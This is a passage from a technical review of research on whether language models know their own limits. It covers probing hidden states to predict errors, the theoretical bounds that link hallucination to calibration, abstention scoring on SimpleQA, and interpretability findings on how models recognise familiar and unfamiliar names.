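The model solves more problems as it reasons for longer, but a linear probe becomes worse at predicting which ones. The exact figures are uncertain because one of the three test sets used to calculate them has only 30 problems, and the model failed just two of those at the highest effort. But the same decline appeared on 2,975 other competition problems, where the rank correlation between the probe's predictions and the model's actual success rates fell from 0.58 to 0.40.

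Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning changes the hidden states so that a straight line no longer separates successes from failures. The neural network probe's results in the table support this where it recovers most of the loss at high effort, but not on the competition problems, where its correlation dropped to 0.11. A simpler explanation is that the remaining failures are harder to predict from the question by any method. Predictions based only on the question's words also got worse, falling from 0.42 to 0.25 on the competition problems, so the linear probe kept a lead of 0.15 to 0.19 throughout. When a model reasons at length, much of what decides the outcome happens after the probe reads the hidden states.

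### Difficulty and the visible text

If a model is good at geography and bad at chemistry, any probe that recognises chemistry questions will get a high AUROC. Such a probe has learned the topic, so it would miss the chemistry facts that the model does know. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) introduced a way to estimate how much of a probe's success comes from the question alone. Once this part was removed, the model's own awareness contributed much less than earlier studies had reported.

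Difficulty is a similar confounder. Lugoloobi and colleagues used competition problems with difficulty ratings based on secondary-school students' results. Their probes predicted these ratings well (rank correlation 0.83 to 0.87), but predicted the model's own success rate much less well from the same hidden states (0.40 to 0.64). How hard people find a problem is therefore easier to read from a model than the model's own limits. The success predictions did contain information beyond human difficulty, since they identified the problems the model would fail better than the ratings did.

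*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) has the most thorough set of controls. Kirin probed Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. The main task was to classify statements in artificial logic puzzles as true, false or unknown.

In earlier versions of the study, the probe read the hidden states up to the line where the model gives its final answer. Kirin then found that 56% of a large sample of responses had stated the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe could have been checking an answer instead of predicting one. In the new test, the probe reads only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and only in responses that have not yet stated an answer. Its AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens the model had written.

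Kirin then tested what else could explain this result:

- The visible text could. DeBERTa, a separate language model trained to predict success from the same question and the same 48 tokens, reached 0.770 without access to the hidden states.
- So could difficulty. On 1,164 new puzzles, token probabilities combined with simple facts about each puzzle, such as the length of the proof it needs, gave 0.681. The hidden states alone gave 0.683. Combining everything gave 0.734, but this gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.
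- Difficulty can't explain differences between two answers to the same puzzle. In 73 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the probe gave the right one a higher score 74% of the time. But a simple classifier that saw only the words managed 75%.

The signal within a puzzle also seems to depend on timing. The probe scored 76% on pairs where the wrong answer came sooner than the right one, but 52%, about chance, on the rest. This is consistent with the model reaching wrong conclusions too quickly. On GSM8K, the same comparison gave 53%, also near chance.

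Probes can still help with abstention despite these controls. A probe that read the reasoning up to the final-answer line raised accuracy on accepted answers from 88.4% to 92.6% at 70% coverage, compared with using only features such as length and token probabilities. The early probe added nothing measurable once four finished answers to the same puzzle were available for comparison, but it gives a warning sooner and with less computation. Kirin also tried seven ways of pushing the hidden states in a promising direction, and none consistently made the model more successful.

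### Whether self-knowledge is private to the model

People often know things about their own minds that an observer can't see. If a model has similar private knowledge of its limits, it should predict its own errors better than another model can. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found only a small advantage of this kind, and later researchers questioned whether it exists.

In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2026, first released in 2025), Xiao, Patil and colleagues trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own and each other's success on the MMLU exam. Given only the questions, Llama predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because Llama gets about 78% of the exam right, so always predicting success would be about as accurate. When also given the answers, Qwen predicted both models' success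 better than Llama did, probably because it has more knowledge of the subject matter.

Their results with a shared predictor are more convincing. They trained Qwen3-8B on graded answers from eight models, including itself, to produce what they called a generalized correctness model. It predicted whether Qwen3-8B's answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a version trained only on Qwen3-8B's own answers. For Phi-3-mini, whose answers were not in its training data, it reached 0.876, while a predictor trained specifically on Phi-3-mini reached 0.853. The shared predictor had more training examples, but if private knowledge mattered much, other models' answers should have been a poor substitute for the model's own.

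The best reply is *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026), which trained probes to predict a model's success from its own hidden states or from those of another model given the same question. On ordinary test sets, a model's own states gave little or no advantage, in agreement with Xiao and colleagues. But the three models compared succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions. A probe on Llama's states can therefore predict Qwen's success by detecting whether Llama knows the answer, which would hide any private knowledge Qwen has.

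To remove this effect, Ashuach and colleagues tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On all three sets of factual questions, each model's own states then predicted its success better than the other models' states did. This advantage was absent in early layers and grew in later ones. There was no such advantage in mathematics. The researchers suggest that success in mathematics depends on the structure of the problem, which any model can detect, while factual recall depends on what a particular model has stored.

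This is good evidence that private information exists. If one model's hidden states were simply better for judging questions in general, they would also best predict the other models' success, and the three models could not all be best at predicting themselves. But the test exaggerates the advantage because it uses a misleading baseline rather than a neutral one. A probe on Llama's states has learned to treat Llama's knowledge as a sign of Qwen's, and on these questions that sign is always wrong.

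Even with that help, the private signal is weak. When Ashuach and colleagues added a fourth, larger model to the comparison, the biggest advantage in AUROC, averaged over layers, was 0.034, for Gemma-2-9B on TriviaQA. They report that this closes 6.8% of the gap between the best rival probe and a perfect score, which implies an AUROC of about 0.50 for the rival and 0.53 for Gemma's own probe. On the questions where private knowledge matters most, Gemma's hidden states therefore predict whether it will be right only slightly better than chance.

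## The 2025 argument that knowing one's limits is the easier task

Experiments on hidden states measure how well existing models assess their own knowledge, while a theoretical argument from 2025 concerns how well models could do so. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post for general readers that accompanied the argument, says that a model need not be large to be intelligent enough to avoid hallucinations. It argues that it can be easier for a small model to know its limits, and that being calibrated "requires much less computation than being accurate".

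For the point about computation, OpenAI cites *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a paper by Kalai, Nachum and a third OpenAI researcher with Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech. They prove a relation between producing valid statements and recognising them. They don't mention small models or a model's recognition of its own errors in the theorem, so OpenAI's claim needs separate support.

### Facts that appear once

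The argument grew out of an earlier result about base models. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) considered arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. One example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A model that predicts text well should give sentences like this some probability, because people write them. But if the model makes one up, it will almost certainly be false.

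The rate of such inventions depends on how many facts the training text leaves out. If the text contains n facts drawn independently from some source, the missing mass is the chance that the next fact from that source is new. Alan Turing's estimate of the missing mass, which I. J. Good published in 1953, is the share of the n facts that appear exactly once. The reasoning is that a fact removed at random from the n is new to the remaining facts only if it appeared once.

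A model that imitates the source has to produce unseen statements about as often as the source does. It can't tell which of them are true, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones. Kalai and Vempala proved that, with a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 · (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√n.

The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors and that all unseen statements look equally likely to be true. The bound can't be much tighter, because a simple calibrated model that memorises its training facts and otherwise guesses comes close to it.

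Calibration, in the unusual sense used here, compares how often a model generates statements with how often they occur in real text. If a model generates each statement in a group with the same probability, their average probability in real text should equal that probability. A model that generates every possible statement equally often passes this test. Kalai and Vempala compare such a model to a forecaster who gives the annual average chance of rain every day.

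Giving up this kind of calibration doesn't in itself prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, worked under similar assumptions and showed that hallucination depends on how often a model produces statements absent from its training text. A badly calibrated model that produces such statements also hallucinates with high probability, and a larger training set doesn't remove the problem as long as the model keeps producing them.

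Kalai and Vempala note that their result is compatible with the evidence that models can identify their own hallucinations, so it does not imply that a model is unaware of its limits. They argue that even a superintelligent model should hallucinate if its goal is to predict text.

### The Is-It-Valid problem

The 2025 paper extends the argument from arbitrary facts to errors of every kind. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible but wrong ones. The training text follows a distribution p over valid statements only, and the model generates statements from a distribution p̂. In the Is-It-Valid problem, each statement comes from p with probability 1/2 and is otherwise chosen uniformly at random from E. The task is to say whether the statement is valid.

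Any language model can serve as a classifier for this problem. It calls a statement x valid if p̂(x) > 1/|E| and invalid otherwise. Kalai and colleagues proved that

generation error ≥ 2 · (classification error) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Generation error is the probability that the model produces a wrong statement. The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of real text that does.

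The proof treats statements above and below the threshold separately:

- Above the threshold, the classifier is mistaken only about wrong statements. Each has a probability of 1/(2|E|) of coming up in the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|. Generation error here is therefore at least twice the classification error.
- Below the threshold, the classifier is mistaken only about valid statements. Twice this classification error is the share of real text below the threshold. The model's output falls below the threshold at least that often, minus δ. At most |V|/|E| of the output can be valid statements from below the threshold, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest is generation error.

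Adding the two parts gives the bound. Ordinary training should make δ small, because if more real text than model output lies above the threshold, the model can improve its predictions by raising the probability of everything above it.

The same bound holds for questions, using the largest number of valid answers and the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of the birthday questions it is asked and spreads its guesses evenly over 365 days for the other 20%. It gives a wrong date 19.9% of the time. As a classifier, it rejects every date for that 20%, because the probability it gives each date, 1/365, is below the threshold of 1/364. It is therefore wrong whenever the test presents a true birthday from that group, which happens 10% of the time. Here δ is zero, so the bound is 20% − 0.3% = 19.7%, just under the actual error rate.

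Kalai and colleagues also extended the result on facts seen once to questions and to training text that contains "I don't know". They call the share of training examples whose question gets an answer exactly once the singleton rate. With N training examples and a probability of at least 99%,

generation error ≥ singleton rate − 2/(fewest wrong answers to any question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

If N is 100 million and 20% of the examples are birthdays that appear once, perhaps in an obituary, the two middle terms come to about 2 percentage points. A calibrated model then gets at least 18% of birthday questions wrong. Examples of "I don't know" in the text don't prevent this, because a calibrated model reproduces how often other people say they don't know a birthday, and that rate is unrelated to whether the model has seen the birthday.

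### What the reduction shows and leaves open

A calibrated model that generates few errors can also judge well whether a statement is valid, by computing a single probability. In this sense, generating is at least as hard as classifying. Calibration is necessary because a model that always says "I don't know" never errs but is useless as a classifier. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) therefore restrict the claim to calibrated models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version published in *Nature*.

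The factor of two makes classification look easier than it is. Someone who knows nothing about birthdays misclassifies half of the test statements but gets over 99% of birthdays wrong, so the factor mainly reflects how much more often guessing succeeds at classification. For multiple-choice questions with C options and one right answer, the factor is 2(1 − 1/C). With two options it falls to 1, which fits the fact that recognising an error on a yes/no question is equivalent to knowing the answer.

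The theorem doesn't establish the converse, that a good classifier can easily become a good generator. Finding a valid answer may take a long search even with a perfect checker.

It also provides little evidence about whether a model can recognise its own errors, because the wrong statements in the test are random. In the birthday example, the model that guesses evenly rejects all of its own guesses and is right to do so 364 times out of 365. A misinformed model might also know 80% of the birthdays but firmly believe one wrong date for each of the other people. Its classification error would again be about 10%, because it would reject those people's true birthdays and nearly all random wrong dates. But it would accept every one of its own errors. The two models would therefore do equally well on the Is-It-Valid problem, even though only the first can recognise its own errors.

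The misinformed model is badly calibrated, with a δ of 20%, so training on error-free text should discourage such beliefs. But real training text contains popular falsehoods, and a model calibrated to that text will repeat them.

### Testing the claim about small models

OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can simply say "I don't know", while a model that knows some has to determine how confident it is. The example compares the difficulty of self-assessment between two models, without comparing it to the difficulty of answering for either one.

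The argument also suggests that recognising one's limits is hardest when knowledge is partial. A model that knows no Māori can decline every question in the language, as long as it recognises the language. A model fluent enough to answer every question can answer them all. A model that can answer half the questions, with no pattern to which half, has to judge each one separately.

Even then, the verdicts may take less room to store than the answers. A yes/no verdict takes at most one bit, while a birthday takes about 8.5 bits. If a model knows the birthdays of half of a million people, a list of whose birthdays it knows takes a million bits, and the known birthdays take over four million. The advantage disappears for yes/no facts, since each takes only one bit too.

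The claim about computation has less support in the paper than OpenAI's wording suggests. Kalai and colleagues prove no general theorem comparing the computation needed for calibration with that needed for accuracy. They show in three places that calibration can be cheap:

- A model that gives every statement the same probability has a δ of zero without knowing anything about the language.
- An efficient algorithm can produce a calibrated model for arbitrary facts. It memorises the answers it has seen and spreads its guesses evenly over the possible answers to other questions.
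- If the task is to decrypt messages without the key, a model that gives every possible message the same probability is calibrated. An accurate model would have to break the cipher.

The decryption example shows a large gap in computation if the cipher is secure. But the calibrated model in that example is equally confident in every answer, so its discrimination is no better than guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the paper, Vempala (2025) calls this calibration a weak form of accuracy. The paper's appendix makes a similar point about stated confidence, which a model can calibrate by getting every answer wrong and reporting 0% confidence each time.

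The theorem is also hard to use as support for the claim because the calibration it describes, agreement with the training text, causes hallucination. If the model that guesses birthdays evenly says "I don't know" instead, its errors disappear but its δ rises from zero to about 20%. Kalai and colleagues want a different property, "behavioural calibration", meaning that a model answers only when its chance of being right exceeds a stated threshold. The theorem doesn't show how much computation that takes.

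"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives an example of a system that never hallucinates. It combines a calculator for sums like 3 + 8 with a database of questions and answers, including the chemical symbol for gold, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. This shows that hallucination is not inevitable, and self-assessment in this system is as easy as looking up a question in a list.

A language model has no such list. Everything it has learned is spread over the same billions of numbers. Models have often made up book and article references, even though most publications appear several times in the training text, so the singleton bound gives no reason to expect errors about them. In the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause could be poor representation, since a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles built from the same text.

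Avoiding errors can take little computation, but avoiding them while still giving the right answers may take much more. For example, if a user requires 75% confidence, a calibrated model that reports 40% confidence in every answer makes no errors because it withholds every answer, including the 40% that are right.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Even if self-assessment is sometimes this easy, models still guess when they could abstain. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that scoring, any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. A random guess at a birthday, for example, earns 1/365 of a point on average.

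Nine of the ten influential tests the paper reviewed give no credit for abstaining. The other, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair reply that contains hallucinations could score 5 or 6.

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target to each question, together with a penalty that makes the target worth following. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −L. If the chance of being right is c, the expected score for answering is

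c − (1 − c)L.

This is positive when c > L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a target t, set t = L/(1 + L), which gives

L = t/(1 − t).

A target of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% requires 3 points and 90% requires 9. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but the 2026 version corrects it.) With a target of zero there is no penalty, and the model should always guess. This policy is Chow's rule with an abstention loss of 1 − t.

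Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in school exams and in research on abstention. The new proposal is to state the penalty in the question, and to do this in the main tests that developers compete on. One model can then be best at every penalty, because it can adjust how often it abstains, whereas under a hidden penalty a cautious model and a bold one may each be right for some unstated purpose.

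### The SimpleQA comparison

OpenAI illustrated the problem by comparing two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-thinking-mini but made almost three times as many errors. For comparison, the table adds o4-mini abstaining on a random half of the questions and a program that always abstains. Scores are points per 100 questions.

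| System | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Share of given answers that are right | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% | −51 | −201 |
| o4-mini, abstaining on a random half | 12% | 37.5% | 50.5% | 24% | −25.5 | −100.5 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% | −4 | −56 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | 0% | 100% | – | 0 | 0 |

If o4-mini withheld half its answers at random, its error rate would fall by 37.5 percentage points, about three quarters of the gap between it and GPT-5-thinking-mini. Most of the improvement in the error rate therefore requires no self-knowledge. The share of right answers is better evidence of self-knowledge. Random abstention would halve o4-mini's share to 12%, but GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right while abstaining slightly more often.

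In the original figures, GPT-5-thinking-mini gives about 2 fewer right answers per 100 questions than o4-mini and makes 49 fewer errors. That would be very good self-assessment if the two models knew equally much, but GPT-5-thinking-mini knows more. Kalai and colleagues report in the 2026 version that it becomes more accurate than o4-mini when the questions state how errors are scored. It must therefore have withheld more right answers than the original figures suggest.

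How good GPT-5-thinking-mini's self-assessment was depends on how many questions it would get right if it always answered. It was right on 46% of the questions it answered. If it would also get 46% right when answering every question, its abstentions were no better than random. This is unlikely, since the full-size GPT-5 got only 50% when told to guess. Even so, with a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, GPT-5-thinking-mini scores slightly worse than a program that always abstains.

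The 2026 results allow a rough estimate of how many of Claude Opus 4.5's withheld answers would have been right. Without scoring instructions, it got 37% of the SimpleQA questions right and 30% wrong, and abstained on 33%. When told to make its best guess, it got 46% right. Assuming its accuracy on the questions it had already answered didn't change, about 27% of the withheld answers would have been right, compared with 55% of those it gave. By this estimate, the model tended to abstain on questions it was more likely to get wrong, but it also withheld a substantial number of right answers.

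### Stated penalties and the cost of checking

Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models from late 2025 with and without stated scoring rules. They also tried a consistency check, in which the model answers twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table gives the average score per question, so an accuracy of 71% appears as 0.71.

| Model | Accuracy, rules unstated | The same, with check | Score at penalty 1, rules unstated | Score at penalty 1, rules stated | The same, with check |
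|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would reject it, but it raised every model's score when the test deducted a point for each error. This supports the argument that the choice of test discourages abstention. The models also abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, so stating a penalty was enough to produce some of the abstention.

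The results at higher penalties support the idea that self-assessment is easy less well. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, worse than if they had never answered, although the instructions told them how abstentions and errors would count. Incentives could still explain this if years of tests that reward guessing had made the models overconfident, but the experiment can't distinguish that from a lack of information about which answers were wrong. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so tests without one are closer to ordinary use.

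A University of Sheffield academic raised a different objection in The Conversation, arguing that a model needs much more computation to decide whether it is certain enough to answer than to guess, and that this will remain true however cheap hardware becomes. Companies that sell fast answers to consumers therefore have a reason to prefer overconfident models, however the tests are scored.

The objection is compatible with OpenAI's claim, which compares the computation needed for calibration with that needed for accuracy. The objection instead compares answering with and without self-assessment, and the extra computation depends on the method. The consistency check takes two answers and a judgement instead of one answer. Using a probe or the model's own output probabilities takes far less computation. Stating the penalty adds only a sentence or two to the question, though the model may then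 reason for longer. Stating it improved all four models' scores when the penalty was 1.

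## Whether the internal signal tracks truth or recall, and whether models use it

Better scoring can encourage a model to abstain, but the model also needs a signal that separates its errors from its right answers. Probes find such a signal in hidden states. The signal could reflect whether an answer is true, or whether the model recalled it rather than made it up. The two usually coincide because most of what a model has stored is true, but they differ when the model recalls something false.

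### Errors with and without a stored link

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that the signal tracks recall. If a model completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", it has probably stored nothing about her and is naming a plausible city. If it completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", it is using a real link between two names that often occur together in its training text. The same link gives the right answer when the question is where Obama taught law. (Their own example of a right answer is that Obama studied in Chicago, which is itself an error of this kind. He went to university in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.)

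To tell the two kinds of error apart, they cut off the information about the subject. Language models use an operation called attention to copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Blocking attention to "Barack Obama" forces the model to name a city without knowing whose birthplace it is. If its predictions hardly change, the original answer didn't depend on Obama. Cheang and colleagues measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the model's original distribution over next tokens, Q is the distribution after blocking, and M is the average of the two, then

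JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M).

The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no token in common. If only two cities are possible and blocking cuts the probability of Chicago from 90% to 10%, the divergence is 0.53.

The two models completed 12,293 factual sentences. Errors with a divergence above the model's average for right answers count as associated hallucinations, which depend on a strong but misleading link to the subject, and errors below that average count as unassociated hallucinations.

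| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Only 16% of LLaMA's errors were associated hallucinations, but the share was higher for more famous subjects. For subjects with the most Wikipedia page views, 52% of LLaMA's answers were right, 14% were associated hallucinations and 34% were unassociated, so 29% of the errors were associated. For subjects with the fewest views, 5% of answers were right, 1% were associated hallucinations and 94% were unassociated.

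Inside LLaMA, associated hallucinations resemble right answers. In both cases, attention carries a lot of information from the subject to the end of the sentence. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that their sorting method partly guarantees this. But they also corrupted the subject's hidden states directly, which changed the model's predictions about as much for associated hallucinations as for right answers, and much less for unassociated hallucinations.

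### Detecting missing knowledge and false belief

If the internal signal tracks recall, detectors should catch unassociated hallucinations and miss associated ones. Cheang and colleagues trained probes on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, then tested them on 200 of each. They also tested two simpler scores, the answer's probability and the subject's popularity. The table gives AUROCs for distinguishing each kind of error from correct answers.

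| Source of the score | LLaMA, unassociated | LLaMA, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the subject | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

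The models were thus about as confident in their associated hallucinations as in their right answers. Training on a mixture of both kinds didn't help, and it lowered the AUROC for unassociated hallucinations on LLaMA from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

Cheang and colleagues found the same contrast when they trained LLaMA to refuse. They trained it to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced one kind of hallucination and to keep its original replies to 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. The model trained on unassociated hallucinations refused 82% of new questions of that kind, while the one trained on associated hallucinations refused only 33% of new associated cases. The model trained on unassociated hallucinations also refused 28% of the associated cases and 29.5% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, so it abstained no more often on false beliefs than on true ones.

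The sorting method exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Cheang and colleagues classed a hallucination as associated only if it depended on its subject more than the average right answer does, so a detector that treats strong dependence on the subject as a sign of truth is bound to fail on these errors. Many right answers also fall below that threshold, so some "unassociated" errors may depend on the subject as much as ordinary right answers do. But a trained probe can use any linear pattern in the hidden states, including one that marks truth directly, and the best AUROC was only 0.69 with 2,000 examples, far more than the 160 that were enough for a good trivia probe.

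Missing knowledge is therefore fairly easy to detect, but false belief is much harder. If LLaMA declined only the questions that led to unassociated hallucinations, it would avoid 84% of its errors, but 29% of its remaining answers would be wrong. A detector with an AUROC of 0.93 for unassociated hallucinations and 0.69 for associated ones would have an overall AUROC of 0.89 on LLaMA's mix of errors, but 0.81 if half of the errors were associated.

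According to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), averages also mislead because existing detection methods do best on replies that already express uncertainty, which the paper doesn't count as hallucinations. In one setting, uncertainty-based methods missed half of all confabulations, which give no verbal sign of doubt. Signals from a model's internal states detected confabulations better than its words did. But methods that used no uncertainty signal were the best group at preventing confabulations, because some of them consult outside knowledge.

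### Clues in the finished answer

Cheang and colleagues mainly probed how the model processes the prompt. Two studies from 2026 looked for further clues in the answer after the model had written it.

*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* tested 12 models on four sets of questions. It used probes to predict whether an answer was right, and blocked the model's attention to the key words of the question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital". The probe's prediction changed for some answers, which the paper calls question-anchored, and stayed the same for the rest, which it calls answer-anchored. For answer-anchored answers, the prediction usually stayed the same even when the model read the answer without the question. Blocking randomly chosen words of the question had almost no effect.

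Question-anchored answers were more often right and concerned better-known subjects. Answer-anchored answers tended to concern obscure subjects, about which the model had little stored information. This fits the recall account, because the question-anchored pathway works when the model has something to recall. The answer-anchored pathway provides an extra clue, but mostly for obscure subjects, where detection was already good. Combining probes specialised for each pathway, or strengthening the more informative pathway, improved the AUROC by up to 10%. The paper doesn't sort errors by their link to the subject, so it can't show whether the gain extends to false beliefs.

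Part of the association with accuracy could also come from how the groups are defined. Suppose blocking the question makes a probe classify every answer as wrong. Its classification then changes only for answers it had classified as right, so only those count as "question-anchored". That group would be more accurate for this reason alone, even with a single pathway.

The second study, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), poses a stronger challenge. People sometimes fail to recall a name but recognise that a suggested name is wrong. Kumaran and colleagues propose that language models have a similar second process, which judges how well a finished answer fits the question. They had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and then asked it whether each answer was correct. A probe read the model's hidden state at the line break just after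 each answer, before the model saw the follow-up question.

The probe predicted whether the model would accept or reject its own answer with an AUROC of 0.986, and 0.958 among wrong answers alone. For wrong answers, the probability the model had given to the answer's tokens predicted this no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.48. The model's evaluation of a wrong answer therefore contains information that those token probabilities do not.

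Kumaran and colleagues also trained a probe to estimate P(IK), the chance that the model knows the answer to a question. Its direction was almost perpendicular to that of the error-detection probe (cosine 0.007). They conclude that the two signals are geometrically independent, but perpendicular probes can still give identical scores. For example, if the first two entries of every hidden state are equal, a probe that reads only the first and a probe that reads only the second are perpendicular but always agree. After controlling for P(IK), Kumaran and colleagues found that the error-detection signal still helped to predict which answers the model would change and which changes would succeed, which is better evidence that the two signals carry different information.

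These results qualify the recall account but don't overturn it. The model accepted 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Since the probe predicts these verdicts, it is very good at predicting when the model will miss an error. Kumaran and colleagues didn't sort the errors by their link to the subject either, so the accepted errors may include many false beliefs.

The verdicts are still useful for deciding when to abstain. If Gemma withheld the answers it rejected, coverage would be about 91% and accuracy would rise from 75.5% to about 82%. Perfect self-assessment would give 83% at that coverage. So most of the rejections are justified, and the main fault is that Gemma rejects too few answers.

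When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the new answer was right only about a third of the time. The probe had an AUROC of 0.61 for predicting which changes would succeed, while the model's stated confidence and token probabilities did no better than chance.

### Familiar names switch off refusal

A signal that a probe can read need not affect what the model does. To test whether it does, researchers change the hidden states and observe the result. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, did this with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

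h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b.

Most of the coefficients a are zero for any given word, so researchers can often work out what a direction represents by checking when its coefficient is positive.

Ferrando and colleagues asked the Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a subject known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. They looked for directions that were active for one group but not the other in all four categories. One direction was active for "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another for "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". The clearest directions were in the middle layers.

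Steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to a hidden state, tests whether that direction affects the model's replies. Adding the "unknown" direction made the 2-billion-parameter chat model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown subjects. It could also make the model refuse questions about a famous player. Removing the direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. The "known" direction had a smaller, opposite effect, and in one example it led the model to invent facts about a basketball player who doesn't exist. Random directions served as a control. The "unknown" direction also reduced attention to the subject's name in later parts of the model, which use the name to look up facts.

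The autoencoders came from the base model, which had learned only to predict text. Recognising unfamiliar names therefore doesn't require training on refusals, and post-training seems to connect an existing signal to refusing. This part of self-assessment needs almost no additional training signal beyond that used to learn the facts.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) found a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced more of its steps. A group of "can't answer" features appears to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. When the model is asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the unfamiliar name leaves these features on, and the model apologises that it has no record of him. The name "Michael Jordan" activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".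 When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact isn't. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors. Several "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline that request too. This kind of failure may explain why associated hallucinations concentrate on popular subjects.

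Lindsey and colleagues stress that their account is incomplete. Their tracing method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and many of their interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Ferrando and colleagues' steering was also strong, at about twice the size of the original hidden state.

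Whether a model recognises a name is also a poor guide to its errors on questions it attempts. Ferrando and colleagues searched separately for a direction that distinguishes right from wrong answers to those questions. The best one in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model responds to text about undisclosed or undetermined facts, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation. It predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73.

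### Confidence as a cause of abstention

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's confidence in a specific answer affects its choice to abstain. They turned SimpleQA into a multiple-choice test and first recorded each model's confidence without offering an option to abstain. Then they asked the same 1,000 questions again with a fifth option for abstaining.

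GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions. Its earlier confidence predicted these abstentions far better than the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant text. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, and each 10-point rise in confidence made abstention about 12 percentage points less likely. The confidence it stated in words also helped predict abstention, though it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

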